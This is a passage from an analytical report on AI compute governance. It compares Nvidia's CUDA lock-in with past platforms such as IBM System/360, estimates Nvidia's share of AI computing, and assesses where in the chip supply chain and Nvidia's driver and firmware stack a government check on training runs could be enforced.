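Until IBM announced System/360 in April 1964, moving a program to a different computer often meant costly conversion, even between two IBM machines. System/360 was a family of computers that ran the same programs and accepted the same disk and tape drives. Nvidia now gets similar compatibility from PTX, an intermediate format that lets CUDA programs written for one generation of its chips run on the next.

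Vickers (2008), in *A Tale of Two EC Cases*, points out that compatibility made it cheap for customers to move up within IBM's range, and therefore relatively expensive to switch to another maker's computers. The gap widened as more firms wrote software for IBM's machines. Wu, in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, reports that the US government estimated IBM's share of general-purpose computer revenue at about 70%. IBM preferred to count all electronic data processing, and put its share of that at about 30%.

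The same standard connections let other firms make parts for the family. Some sold disk drives that plugged into IBM's machines. Amdahl, founded by one of System/360's chief designers, sold processors that ran IBM's software. Customers who switched to Amdahl kept all their programs but stopped buying IBM's processors, so they remained tied to the platform while IBM's control over the hardware weakened. IBM still had advantages over such rivals. It knew about changes to the connections first and could sell memory and processor as one package. It also cut prices when rivals appeared.

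In 1969 IBM began to charge separately for much of its software. Independent software companies already existed, but computer manufacturers undercut them by giving programs away with their machines, according to the Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product*. Estimates of the industry's worldwide product revenue for 1969 range from $20 million to $50 million. By 1975 it was $400 million, according to the Australian Computer Society.

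Sources disagree about whether antitrust litigation made IBM separate its software from its hardware. Control Data, a rival computer maker, sued IBM in December 1968, and the Justice Department followed in early 1969. Wu credits the litigation with pushing IBM to make the change. Williams, an IBM participant, agrees in an interview held by the Computer History Museum (1985), calling it a response to Control Data's suit and the prospect of a government one. But Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) argues that IBM would probably have done it anyway, because computer companies bundle and unbundle products all the time. Vickers, who worked on IBM's European defence as a very junior economist, likewise points to customers' growing demand for separate software. Williams's account is better evidence about the timing because he was involved, but it doesn't rule out that IBM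 would have made the same change a few years later.

Unbundling left customers tied to IBM's architecture and gave them another reason to stay with it, since they could now buy more programs for IBM-compatible machines.

The antitrust cases achieved less than their length suggests. The Justice Department's trial began in 1975, and the department dropped the case as "without merit" in 1982. Wu argues that the case still changed IBM's conduct, since company lawyers decided what executives could say in meetings, and IBM avoided exclusive contracts and never tried to buy Microsoft. In Europe, IBM settled in August 1984. It promised to publish interface information for new System/370 hardware within 120 days of announcing a product, and to offer processors without main memory. Its chairman, John Opel, said the settlement required no significant changes (*IBM to help others*, Papers Past). In 1988,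 IBM agreed to extend the arrangement (Los Angeles Times, 1988). *IBM to Extend Antitrust Accord With EC Commission Beyond '90* reported that the settlement had not cut into IBM's dominance in Europe, where it still supplied about a third of all computer hardware, software and services.

The personal computer did IBM far more damage. IBM launched its PC in August 1981, the same month it filed its defence with the European Commission, and built it from parts and software that other firms could also buy. Vickers judges that whatever market power IBM still had around 1980 "soon evaporated". That is true of computing as a whole but not of mainframes. In the mid-1990s the Department of Justice still thought that IBM might have market power in the System/360 line and its successors. *IBM offers concession in EU antitrust case* (Steinhauser, 2011) reports that the European Commission opened two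 more investigations into IBM's mainframe business in July 2010. The platform was 46 years old by then, and IBM still sells mainframes that can run programs from the 1960s.

### Microsoft Windows

IBM hired Microsoft to supply the PC's operating system and let it license the system to other manufacturers. Dozens of them built compatible PCs, and Microsoft supplied nearly all of them, first with MS-DOS and then with Windows, which became dominant after version 3.0 was released in 1990.

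In the US government's 1998 antitrust case against Microsoft, the courts used the term "applications barrier to entry" for what kept users on Windows. People buy the operating system with the most programs, and developers write programs for the system with the most users. The trial judge found that Windows had more than 70,000 applications. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers to its competing system, OS/2 Warp, and to clone part of the Windows programming interface, but at its peak OS/2 Warp had about 2,500 applications and a tenth of the market.

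The Microsoft case centered on middleware, software that sits between an operating system and its applications. Programs written for Netscape's web browser or Sun's Java language could have run on any operating system that supported them, which would have weakened the applications barrier. PyTorch and Triton pose a similar threat to CUDA. In 2001 an appeals court upheld many of the findings that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly by obstructing this software, but it threw out an order to split the company. A 2002 settlement required Microsoft to disclose certain interfaces, and in 2008 a court extended the remedy because of delays in licensing them.

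Microsoft never faced a compatible rival like Amdahl, which sold mainframes that ran IBM's software. Farrell and Klemperer observe that a barrier to incompatible rivals matters most when something also blocks compatible ones. Secrecy and intellectual property blocked compatible rivals to Windows. In 1993, volunteers began work on Wine, a translation layer that runs Windows programs on Linux and similar systems. It was too unreliable for ordinary users for most of its history, and reached a mass audience only after the games company Valve invested in it and released its own version in 2018.

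The web and the smartphone eventually moved most new consumer computing away from Microsoft. Bresnahan and colleagues note that Microsoft won the browser war but still had little role in mass-market computing on the internet. Apple and Google's Android took the phone market, and Microsoft gave up its own phone system in the late 2010s. Windows still runs on most personal computers. An authority that had governed personal computing through Microsoft alone would therefore still reach nearly every office in the world, but not most of what people now do on their phones.

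### Intel's x86

Intel's x86 is an instruction set, the list of machine-code commands that a processor can execute. It dates from 1978 and became a standard when IBM chose an Intel chip for its PC. Every program compiled for MS-DOS or Windows then made it a little harder for its owner to switch away from x86.

In the late 1980s and 1990s, Sun, Digital Equipment (DEC), IBM and others challenged Intel's x86 architecture with RISC processors, which use simpler instructions that a chip can execute quickly. According to *Deep Moats and Platform Shifts in Computing*, an essay that compares this contest with CUDA's, DEC's Alpha was faster than Intel's Pentium, Sun's SPARC was more open, and PowerPC had Apple, IBM and Motorola behind it. But Intel sold far more chips, which paid for better factories and designs. It also adopted its rivals' ideas. From 1995 its Pentium Pro broke each complicated x86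 instruction into simpler steps inside the chip, so customers got much of the benefit of RISC without changing their software.

Intel never controlled x86 as completely as x86 locked in its users. IBM wanted a second supplier for the PC's processor, so Intel licensed AMD to make compatible chips. Intel tried to shut AMD out in the mid-1980s, but after years of litigation AMD kept the right to sell x86 processors. This mattered most in 2003, when Intel was promoting Itanium, a new 64-bit design that ran x86 programs poorly, and AMD extended x86 itself to 64 bits. Customers preferred AMD's version, and Intel had to adopt it. Although Intel owned the dominant platform, it could not move users to a design they didn't want, because AMD offered a compatible alternative.

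*Deep Moats and Platform Shifts in Computing* concludes that Intel "did not lose to a RISC architecture" but to a shift in the market, when smartphones needed low power more than compatibility with old PC programs. But Arm, whose designs took the phone market, is itself a RISC architecture. Unlike the RISC designs of the 1990s, Arm's designs improved for years in phones, which Intel had neglected, before moving into laptops and data centres.

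Apple made that move in 2020, when it began replacing the Intel chips in its Macs with its own Arm-based ones. Its Rosetta 2 software translated x86 programs into Arm code, mostly before they first ran. Apple also built a mode into its chips that handles memory operations in the same order as an x86 processor, which made translated programs faster. AMD's decision to copy the thread groups of Nvidia's GPUs in its MI455X follows similar reasoning. Translation alone would not have been enough, since DEC had sold a translator for running x86 programs on Alpha in the 1990s and Alpha still failed. Apple also had a faster chip, controlled the operating system and stopped selling the old machines, so developers had strong reasons to produce Arm versions.

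### 3dfx's Glide

Glide is the closest of these cases to CUDA in form. It was 3dfx's proprietary programming interface for its graphics chips, and the company gave it to developers free to help sell its hardware. 3dfx released its first Voodoo graphics card in 1996, when most PCs drew three-dimensional games slowly on the main processor. Glide was small and closely matched to the chip, so games that used it ran fast and looked better. Many of the leading games of the next two years supported it, and some players bought a 3dfx card for that reason alone.

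Glide lost its importance in about four years. Microsoft improved Direct3D, its graphics interface for Windows, and the makers of professional workstations had already established OpenGL, an open standard. A game written for either could run on any maker's card. Once Nvidia and others had cards as fast as 3dfx's, a studio that supported only Glide lost customers and got no benefit in return. 3dfx threatened legal action against makers of "wrappers", translation layers that ran Glide games on other cards, and then published Glide's source code in late 1999, when few studios still needed it. Nvidia agreed in December 2000 to buy most of 3dfx's assets.

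Direct competitors beat 3dfx in its own market, without needing a new segment, partly because game code had a short life. A game earned most of its money within a year or two, and its successor often had a new graphics engine, so studios could switch interfaces when they would have been rewriting the code anyway. Mainframe customers, by contrast, ran payroll and accounting programs for decades, and each year's additions made those programs harder to replace.

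Scientific programs written in CUDA can last for decades, while a leading AI company rewrites many of its most important kernels for each new model or generation of chips. A company that has to rewrite a kernel anyway can write it for a different platform with little extra work.

### The right to copy an interface

Amdahl, AMD and the makers of Glide wrappers all let customers keep their programs when they changed suppliers. Whether someone can lawfully do this for CUDA depends partly on copyright, and the two closest court cases are about other software.

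Google v. Oracle, which the US Supreme Court decided in April 2021, concerned Android's use of Java. A programming interface consists largely of declarations, which give each function's name, its inputs and what it returns. CUDA's declaration of `cudaMalloc`, for example, specifies that a program must supply a size and a place to store the address of the new memory. Separate implementing code carries out the function. Google wrote its own implementing code but copied about 11,500 lines of Java's declarations so that Java programmers could use what they already knew. The court ruled six to two that this was fair use, an exception to copyright that depends on the purpose and effect of the copying.

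The ruling in Google v. Oracle offers only limited help to a company that reimplements CUDA. The judges assumed, without deciding, that copyright covers Java's declarations. They also relied on Google having taken the interface to smartphones, a new setting where Java's owner had not succeeded. AMD would be using CUDA's interface to sell data-centre GPUs that compete with Nvidia's own, and a court could see that as simply replacing Nvidia's product. Like Google, though, AMD would be using the interface to let programmers reuse their skills, and would write its own implementing code.

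European law is more generous on this point. In SAS Institute v. World Programming (2012), the EU's Court of Justice considered a program that World Programming, a British company, had written to run scripts in the language of SAS, an American maker of statistical software. World Programming had studied a licensed copy of SAS's product and its manuals but had not seen the source code. The court held that the EU's software copyright directive does not protect a program's functions, programming language or data formats. It also held that a licensee may observe and test a program to work out the ideas behind it, and that a contract cannot take this right away.

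World Programming lost the same dispute in the United States, where a federal court in North Carolina found that it had breached a ban on reverse engineering in SAS's licence and had obtained the licence by fraud. The court awarded SAS about $79 million after tripling the damages, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2017. A company that won on copyright could therefore still be liable for breaching its licence.

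Nvidia relies on a contract too, and neither case tested a clause like its ban on translating the output of CUDA's compiler for other makers' chips. European law gives users a limited right to decompile a program when interoperability requires it, which might override part of the ban there. It is unclear whether that right covers translating a customer's finished program every time it runs, as ZLUDA does, or how an American court would treat a company that never accepted Nvidia's licence. Patents could also block translation. Large companies with assets to lose may avoid translation for these reasons, even if they would probably win in court.

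### What the cases suggest about CUDA

| Platform | What held users | How long the owner dominated | What loosened its hold | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360 | Custom programs that ran across a whole family of machines | 1964 to the 1980s in computing overall, far longer in mainframes | Compatible processors, then the PC | Mainframes that run the old programs |
| Microsoft Windows | The largest stock of applications, with no compatible rival | About 1990 to 2010 in personal computing | The web and smartphones | Dominance on desktop and laptop PCs |
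| Intel x86 | Compiled PC software, plus the scale of Intel's sales | About 1981 to the 2010s, with AMD as a compatible rival | AMD's extension, then Arm chips from phones upward | x86 itself, with two main suppliers |
| 3dfx Glide | Games tuned for the fastest card | About 1996 to 2000 | Equally fast cards and shared interfaces | Wrappers for old games |

CUDA most resembles IBM's System/360. Like IBM, Nvidia sells the machines and also writes the software that lets old programs run on new ones. Microsoft, by contrast, mainly sold software for other firms' PCs, and Intel had a licensed competitor almost from the start. AMD's HIP and Spectral Compute's SCALE let users run existing programs on another company's processors, roughly as Amdahl did. If the comparison holds, existing CUDA code will keep many users on Nvidia's platform for decades, while compatible hardware and new kinds of computing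 reduce Nvidia's share of total computing.

The comparison with IBM's mainframes is weakest for the largest buyers, because Nvidia's best customers are also the ones most able to leave. IBM sold to thousands of banks, insurers and government offices, almost none of which could have designed a computer. Google and Amazon design AI chips and run them in their own data centres. Farrell and Klemperer note that large adopters may care less than small ones about compatibility with everyone else, and a buyer the size of Google or Amazon doesn't have to wait for others to move first.

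The other big difference is that AI can now write code. Banks kept old mainframe programs partly because rewriting them was slow and risky and few people still understood them. Coding agents already reduce the work of rewriting GPU kernels, especially for inference. None of the four earlier platforms faced a tool that made moving programs easier in general, so CUDA's lock-in may not last as long as theirs did.

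*Deep Moats and Platform Shifts in Computing* gives reasons to expect the opposite. Nvidia improves its products faster than Intel did in the 1990s and earns higher margins, which pay for research and for acquisitions such as its $20 billion Groq deal. Its challengers are divided, since many rival chips come from cloud companies that mainly want to cut their own bills. Moving a frontier training system to other hardware can also take several years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, by the essay's estimate. That is a serious obstacle for most companies but a smaller one for the largest. A buyer that spends $10 billion a year on chips and could save 20% would save $6 billion over three years, twelve times the cost of a $500 million port.

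The essay treats continued dominance and gradual commoditisation as alternative futures for Nvidia, but the mainframe's history suggests that both could happen at once, for different users. CUDA will probably still run a great deal of scientific and commercial software in the mid-2030s, but well before then the largest AI developers will probably do a falling share of their computing on it, starting with inference. Inference doesn't quite fit Bresnahan and Greenstein's idea of a new segment, because Nvidia already sells many chips for it, often to the same companies that train models. That overlap could speed up the shift away from CUDA, since a company that has learned to run its models on a rival's chips has done part of the work of training on them.

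Four cases cannot support a firmer forecast. They are famous partly because their owners became so dominant or fell so far, whereas a random sample would include many forgotten platforms. They also overlap, because IBM's launch of the PC in 1981 helped to end its own dominance and created that of Microsoft and Intel. A new segment displaced the incumbent in three of the four. Even if the cases were independent and random, that result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true frequency anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The cases are even weaker evidence about timing, since Glide lasted about four years and IBM's mainframe line has lasted more than sixty.

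## How much AI computing a check at Nvidia would cover

A government check at Nvidia today would cover only the computing done on Nvidia's chips. In late 2025, those chips provided about two-thirds of the AI computing power that the main chip makers sold. Google's and Amazon's own chips made up most of the rest, and two of the leading AI developers depend heavily on them.

### Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing

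The most detailed public estimates of AI chip sales come from Epoch AI, a research group that works them out from company accounts, prices and analysts' reports. Its *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) by comparing its peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

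Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* uses the same measure for the last quarter of 2025.

| Maker | H100e sold, October–December 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google (TPU) | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon (Trainium) | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for these figures run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which publishes its revenue from AI computing, and least confident about Amazon. If Google's true sales were 1.5 times the table's figure, Nvidia's share would be 59%, and if they were two-thirds of it, Nvidia's share would be 71%.

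Google's sales have since grown quickly, but so has the whole market. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. These provide about 2 million H100e of computing power, about twice what Broadcom shipped in the previous quarter and twice the figure for late 2025. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, total sales in the third quarter of 2026 would have been about 9 million H100e, and the TPU's share would still have been 22%. The share may have been somewhat higher, because Nvidia was between chip generations. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recognised any revenue from its new Rubin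 chips by the end of July.

All these numbers count chips and don't measure CUDA's influence. If Nvidia published CUDA's source code, a check that worked through its hardware would cover the same share of computing until customers began to buy from other suppliers.

### Why revenue and unit counts mislead

Estimates of Nvidia's share can be much higher or lower than two-thirds, depending on what they count. Sastry and colleagues put it at over 90% for early 2024, but they counted only data-centre GPUs, which excludes TPUs and Trainium chips.

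Revenue figures also exaggerate Nvidia's importance, because its customers pay far more per operation than Google and Amazon pay for their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 sold for about $25,000 in 2025, while Google paid about $12,000 for its seventh-generation TPU and Amazon paid about $4,000 for a Trainium2, which has about two-thirds of an H100's arithmetic speed.

| | H100 | TPU v7 | Trainium2 |
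|---|---|---|---|
| Share of units | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share of spending | 61% | 29% | 10% |
| Share of computing power | 25% | 58% | 17% |

The example is unfavorable to Nvidia because it compares the H100, a 2022 design, with the TPU v7, which came out in 2025. Nvidia's newer chips do more operations per dollar than the H100. But the general reason for the gap, Nvidia's higher margin, remains. Nvidia's gross margin is around 75%, while Broadcom's margin on TPUs is probably nearer 60%, and Amazon does much of the design work in a company it owns.

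Unit counts can mislead in the other direction. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) puts Google's planned output in the same range as Nvidia's projected shipments. Shilov's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* (2026) reports an analyst's claim that Google could overtake Nvidia that year. But Google makes small, cheap TPUs for inference as well as large ones for training, so it is hard to estimate computing power from either forecast without knowing the mix of chips.

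Computing power is the right measure for a limit on training runs, since such limits are usually set in FLOP. It is a poorer guide to inference, which depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. A rule on inference might therefore cover a noticeably different share of it than the tables here suggest.

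### New sales and chips already in use

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps only 12 to 16 million of these were running, because a chip can take months to get from the factory to a working data centre.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at over 60%. Subtracting Google's and Amazon's own chips from the world total of 20 million H100e gives an upper limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned almost 4 million H100e of TPUs, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it had more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place, or about 0.9 million H100e. That leaves about 75% for Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and everyone else, so Nvidia's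 share of the installed base was somewhere between 60% and 75%, similar to its share of new sales.

The two can come apart quickly. If sales grow by a factor g each year, the chips sold in the last t years make up this fraction of all those ever sold:

1 − 1/gᵗ

If the installed base of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, chips added since the start will make up 60% of it after one year and 84% after two. If Nvidia's share of new sales dropped from 65% to 50% and stayed there, its share of the installed base would fall to 56% in one year and 52% in two.

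By the same arithmetic, if Nvidia built a new security feature into every chip from today and its sales kept growing at the market's recent rate, 60% of its installed computing power would have the feature in a year. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, only 33% would. A regulator who can only change new hardware would therefore reach a much larger share of computing power during a boom. But many older chips would still be running without the feature. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because it expects most chips sold since 2023 to still be in service.

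The totals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* omit some chips that a regulator would care about, including gaming cards and the processors that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. The estimate for China leaves out smuggled chips, but the worldwide totals include them because those totals are based on Nvidia's revenue from the original sales.

### Which developers could train without Nvidia

Developers' mixes of chips vary too much for an average share of two-thirds to be reassuring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

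| Developer | H100e in use | 90% interval | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | TPU |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Trainium, TPU and Nvidia |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Nvidia |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Nvidia |

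Google is the clearest case of a developer that a check at Nvidia would miss. It trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that TPUs provide about three-quarters of Google's computing power. Google also says that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, whose customers often want Nvidia's chips, so DeepMind itself may need hardly any Nvidia chips.

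Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips. At the end of 2025 it had about 500,000 H100e of Trainium2 at an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, and was renting more Trainium chips and TPUs elsewhere. In October 2025 Anthropic and Google confirmed a deal for up to a million TPUs. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's filing to go public shows that about $400 billion of its computing commitments are tied to TPUs. But Anthropic has also moved towards Nvidia, agreeing in 2026 to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e of Nvidia's chips.

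OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI could not have done much frontier training in 2025 without Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes OpenAI as using mostly Nvidia chips, mainly through long-term cloud contracts.

Suppose that a check reached every Nvidia chip, that OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI used only Nvidia chips, and that Google DeepMind used none. If Anthropic's only non-Nvidia chips had been those in New Carlisle, the check would have covered 4.0 million of the five developers' 6.1 million H100e, or 66%, the same as Nvidia's share of the whole market. But coverage would have varied by developer, from 100% at OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI to 58% at Anthropic and zero at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's true figure must have been lower, since it also had TPUs and Trainium chips elsewhere.

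A check that misses only a small share of AI computing power can still miss a very large training run. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Running at 30% of their peak, the chips in New Carlisle could complete 10²⁶ operations in about four days. California's frontier AI law starts to apply to a model at that size. The chips made up about 2.5% of all the AI computing power ever sold. In June 2025, when the site was smaller, it was already the largest AI data centre in the world by computing power, according to Epoch AI, but asking Nvidia about it would have revealed nothing.

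The developers that relied on Nvidia in 2025 are now buying alternatives. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it plans to buy TPUs. It has also designed a chip with Broadcom, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the chip had begun shipping by September. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in June that the company had a contract to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips in 2027, as part of a plan for 10 gigawatts by 2029. Tan also promised Anthropic another 5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027, and Meta 3 gigawatts of its own MTIA chips through 2028, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. For comparison, all of OpenAI's computing capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

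Some of this hardware may arrive late or not at all, and Broadcom has an interest in promoting it. Nvidia will also ship more, so its market share may not fall far. But if even half of these plans go ahead, OpenAI and Meta will join Google and Anthropic in having enough non-Nvidia hardware for a frontier training run by about 2028. Their software is less certain to be ready for training on it, since most of the successful moves away from CUDA so far have been for inference.

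### Chinese developers

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules, according to its December 2024 technical report. Although DeepSeek used Nvidia's chips, a check on large clusters might still have missed it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, about five times the size of DeepSeek's cluster.

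Nvidia's legal sales to China have also stopped and started as US policy has changed. It sold the H800 there until October 2023 and the weaker H20 from early 2024 to April 2025. Chips already in China, whether sold legally or smuggled, will lack any feature that Nvidia adds to new chips. Nvidia might have a record of who first bought a smuggled chip, but not of who has it now.

Huawei's share is hard to establish. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Huawei Ascend processors and Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. By any of these estimates, Huawei has a small share of the world market, but its chips could be a large part of the computing available to a particular Chinese laboratory. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, where a check on Nvidia's cloud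 customers could cover them.

### Other places to put a check

Nvidia is in the middle of a long supply chain. The companies above it also supply nearly all of its rivals, and the cloud companies below it run the machines.

| Where | Number of firms | Coverage | What they can observe | Contact with a chip after sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, lithography machines | 1 | Nearly all advanced AI chips made outside China | Which factories have its machines | None |
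| TSMC, fabrication and packaging | 1 with nearly all the capacity | Nearly all advanced AI chips made outside China | Each chip's design, the quantity and the customer | None |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | Nearly all advanced AI chips | How much memory each customer buys | None |
| Nvidia | 1 | About two-thirds of new computing power | The first buyer, plus data from machines whose owners share it | Driver and firmware updates |
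| Hyperscalers | 5 | 71% of the installed base | Who rents the chips, for how long, and their power use and network traffic | Continuous |

ASML has the widest coverage but the least precise control. Its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it stays in contact with the factories because the machines need regular servicing. But the same machine can make processors for AI, phones or laptops, and ASML doesn't decide which. If ASML refused to sell more machines, the supply of AI chips would also take years to be affected, because the existing machines would keep running.

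TSMC knows much more about the chips it makes. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all compete for its production lines and for its method of joining processors to memory, which Koopmanschap and Barten say has no alternative at a comparable scale or yield. TSMC could therefore count almost every new AI chip and report who ordered it. Shilov's report suggests Google could turn to Intel's factories to meet its targets, which might weaken TSMC's control but would not weaken ASML's, because Intel also uses ASML's machines.

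All advanced AI chips from the big designers also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity. A regulator would need all three to cooperate, two of them South Korean and one American, but their sales figures would help check TSMC's count. A large order for memory with no matching order for processors would suggest somebody was making AI chips elsewhere.

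These companies have no further dealings with a chip once it leaves the factory. The factory can supply a starting count, but someone else has to watch the chips afterwards, with the cameras, inspectors or secure hardware that Scher and Thiergart suggest. Upstream firms also can't do anything about the roughly 20 million H100e already sold by the end of 2025.

The hyperscalers are best placed to see how AI computing power is used. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They know which customer is renting each machine and can cut that customer off within minutes. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips, so a check at their cloud companies would cover nearly all their computing. Anthropic also uses TPUs and Trainium, which aren't Nvidia chips, so this check would cover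 far more of its work than a check at Nvidia.

This advantage is weaker for Google and Meta, which develop frontier models on their own machines and so would be reporting on themselves. Meta doesn't rent out chips, and without its roughly 10% the hyperscalers' share falls to about 60%. Ownership is also becoming more complicated, because Anthropic plans to buy large numbers of TPUs, and Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

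A check at Nvidia would add the most in the 29% of computing power that the hyperscalers don't own. Neoclouds, SpaceXAI, smaller companies and Chinese buyers hold that part. Google and Amazon owned almost all TPUs and Trainium chips at the end of 2025, so the 29% consists of Nvidia chips, apart from Huawei's and some of AMD's. Ownership records are also worst for this part. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company. (They write "chips", but the total matches Epoch AI's count of H100 equivalents.) Chinese owners held about 1.1 million of the rest, and a mix of small and unknown owners held 3.4 million.

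Nvidia's sales records don't always show who ends up owning its GPUs, because it delivers many of them to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers and sell them on. But unlike TSMC and the memory makers, Nvidia releases new drivers and firmware that fix bugs and make the chips faster, which gives the eventual owners a reason to come back to it.

A government could apply the check to Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD instead of Nvidia alone. These four American companies sold 97% of the computing power in the late-2025 figures. Each writes the low-level software for its own chips, so each has the access to the chip that makes Nvidia attractive for a check. A rule covering all four would also reach Google DeepMind, which a rule for Nvidia alone would miss, and would remove much of the incentive to switch vendors to avoid a check. The government would need to add OpenAI's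 and Meta's own chips as they arrive. Broadcom helps design those chips and Google's TPUs, and it places the orders with TSMC for at least the TPUs, so it could report chip numbers even though it doesn't run the machines.

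## Which parts of Nvidia's stack could enforce a rule

After Nvidia sells a chip, it reaches the chip through drivers and firmware, which run on machines that other people own. In most layers of the stack, an owner who objected to a check could remove it. The exceptions are the signed firmware that runs on the GPU itself and the key and boot code built into its silicon.

### From PyTorch down to the silicon

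| Layer | What a check there could observe | What it could refuse | Can the owner replace the layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, such as PyTorch | The whole model and the progress of its training | Any operation | Yes, the source code is public |
| CUDA libraries and compiler | The type and size of each operation | Nvidia's fast routines | Mostly, at some cost in speed |
| User-level driver | Every kernel launch | Any launch | Hard to rewrite, but the owner can keep an old version |
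| Kernel-level driver | Which programs use the GPU and its memory | Access to the GPU | Yes, the source code is public |
| Signed firmware on the GPU | The chip's identity, set-up and running time | All use of the chip | Only with another version that Nvidia has signed |
| Hardware root of trust | Whether firmware is genuine | Firmware without a valid signature | No |

A check near the top of the stack could collect the most information but would be the easiest to remove. Code added to PyTorch could record a model's size and how long its training lasts, but anyone can delete that code. Calls to cuBLAS include the dimensions of each matrix, so a counter there could calculate the number of operations. NCCL requires the number of GPUs sharing a job, which would help a regulator recognise a large training run. But AMD already maintains a modified copy of NCCL, and a GPU owner can avoid cuBLAS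 by using kernels written in Triton or generated by an AI agent. The owner can also keep an older copy of any library that doesn't contain the check.

The driver has two parts. The user-level part runs inside each CUDA program and handles every kernel launch, so it could count or block launches. Nvidia keeps this part's source code secret, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to infer what it does by watching it run for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the H100.

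The kernel-level part runs in the core of the operating system, also called a kernel, which is unrelated to GPU kernels. Nvidia released the first production-ready open version, for data-centre GPUs, in May 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia transitioning to open-source GPU kernel modules for Linux*, and later made it the default. Owners can edit and rebuild this code, so a check placed there would work only on owners who didn't remove it.

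The GPU System Processor (GSP) is a small control processor on the chip that sits below the driver. Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* explains that the GSP takes over start-up and management tasks the driver used to perform on the CPU, and that its firmware is distributed with the driver. Owners of recent chips can't easily avoid this firmware. According to Nvidia's driver manual, Blackwell and later chips work only with the open kernel-level driver, and Nvidia lists as a known issue that users of that driver cannot disable the firmware. The owner of a Blackwell chip can therefore rewrite the kernel-level driver but still has to run Nvidia's firmware beneath it.

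Even Nouveau, an independent open-source driver for Linux, depends on Nvidia's firmware. Its developers wrote their own code for managing the GPU, and that code exchanges messages with the GSP through a pair of queues. But the firmware running on the GSP comes from Nvidia's proprietary driver package, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*.

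### How a chip recognises Nvidia's firmware

To sign firmware, Nvidia computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and signs the hash with a private key it keeps secret. The chip recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. Someone who takes the chip apart and reads the public key still can't use it to sign a different version.

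Gu and colleagues describe a chain of firmware checks on the H100. Permanent boot code checks the firmware of a security processor. That processor checks a small loader for the GSP, and the loader checks the main GSP firmware before running it. On some boards, a separate security chip also checks the security processor's firmware.

Signatures alone would not stop an owner from reinstalling an old version, because Nvidia signed that one too. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number that can only go up. Once an update has raised the number, the chip rejects any older version.

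### How attestation works

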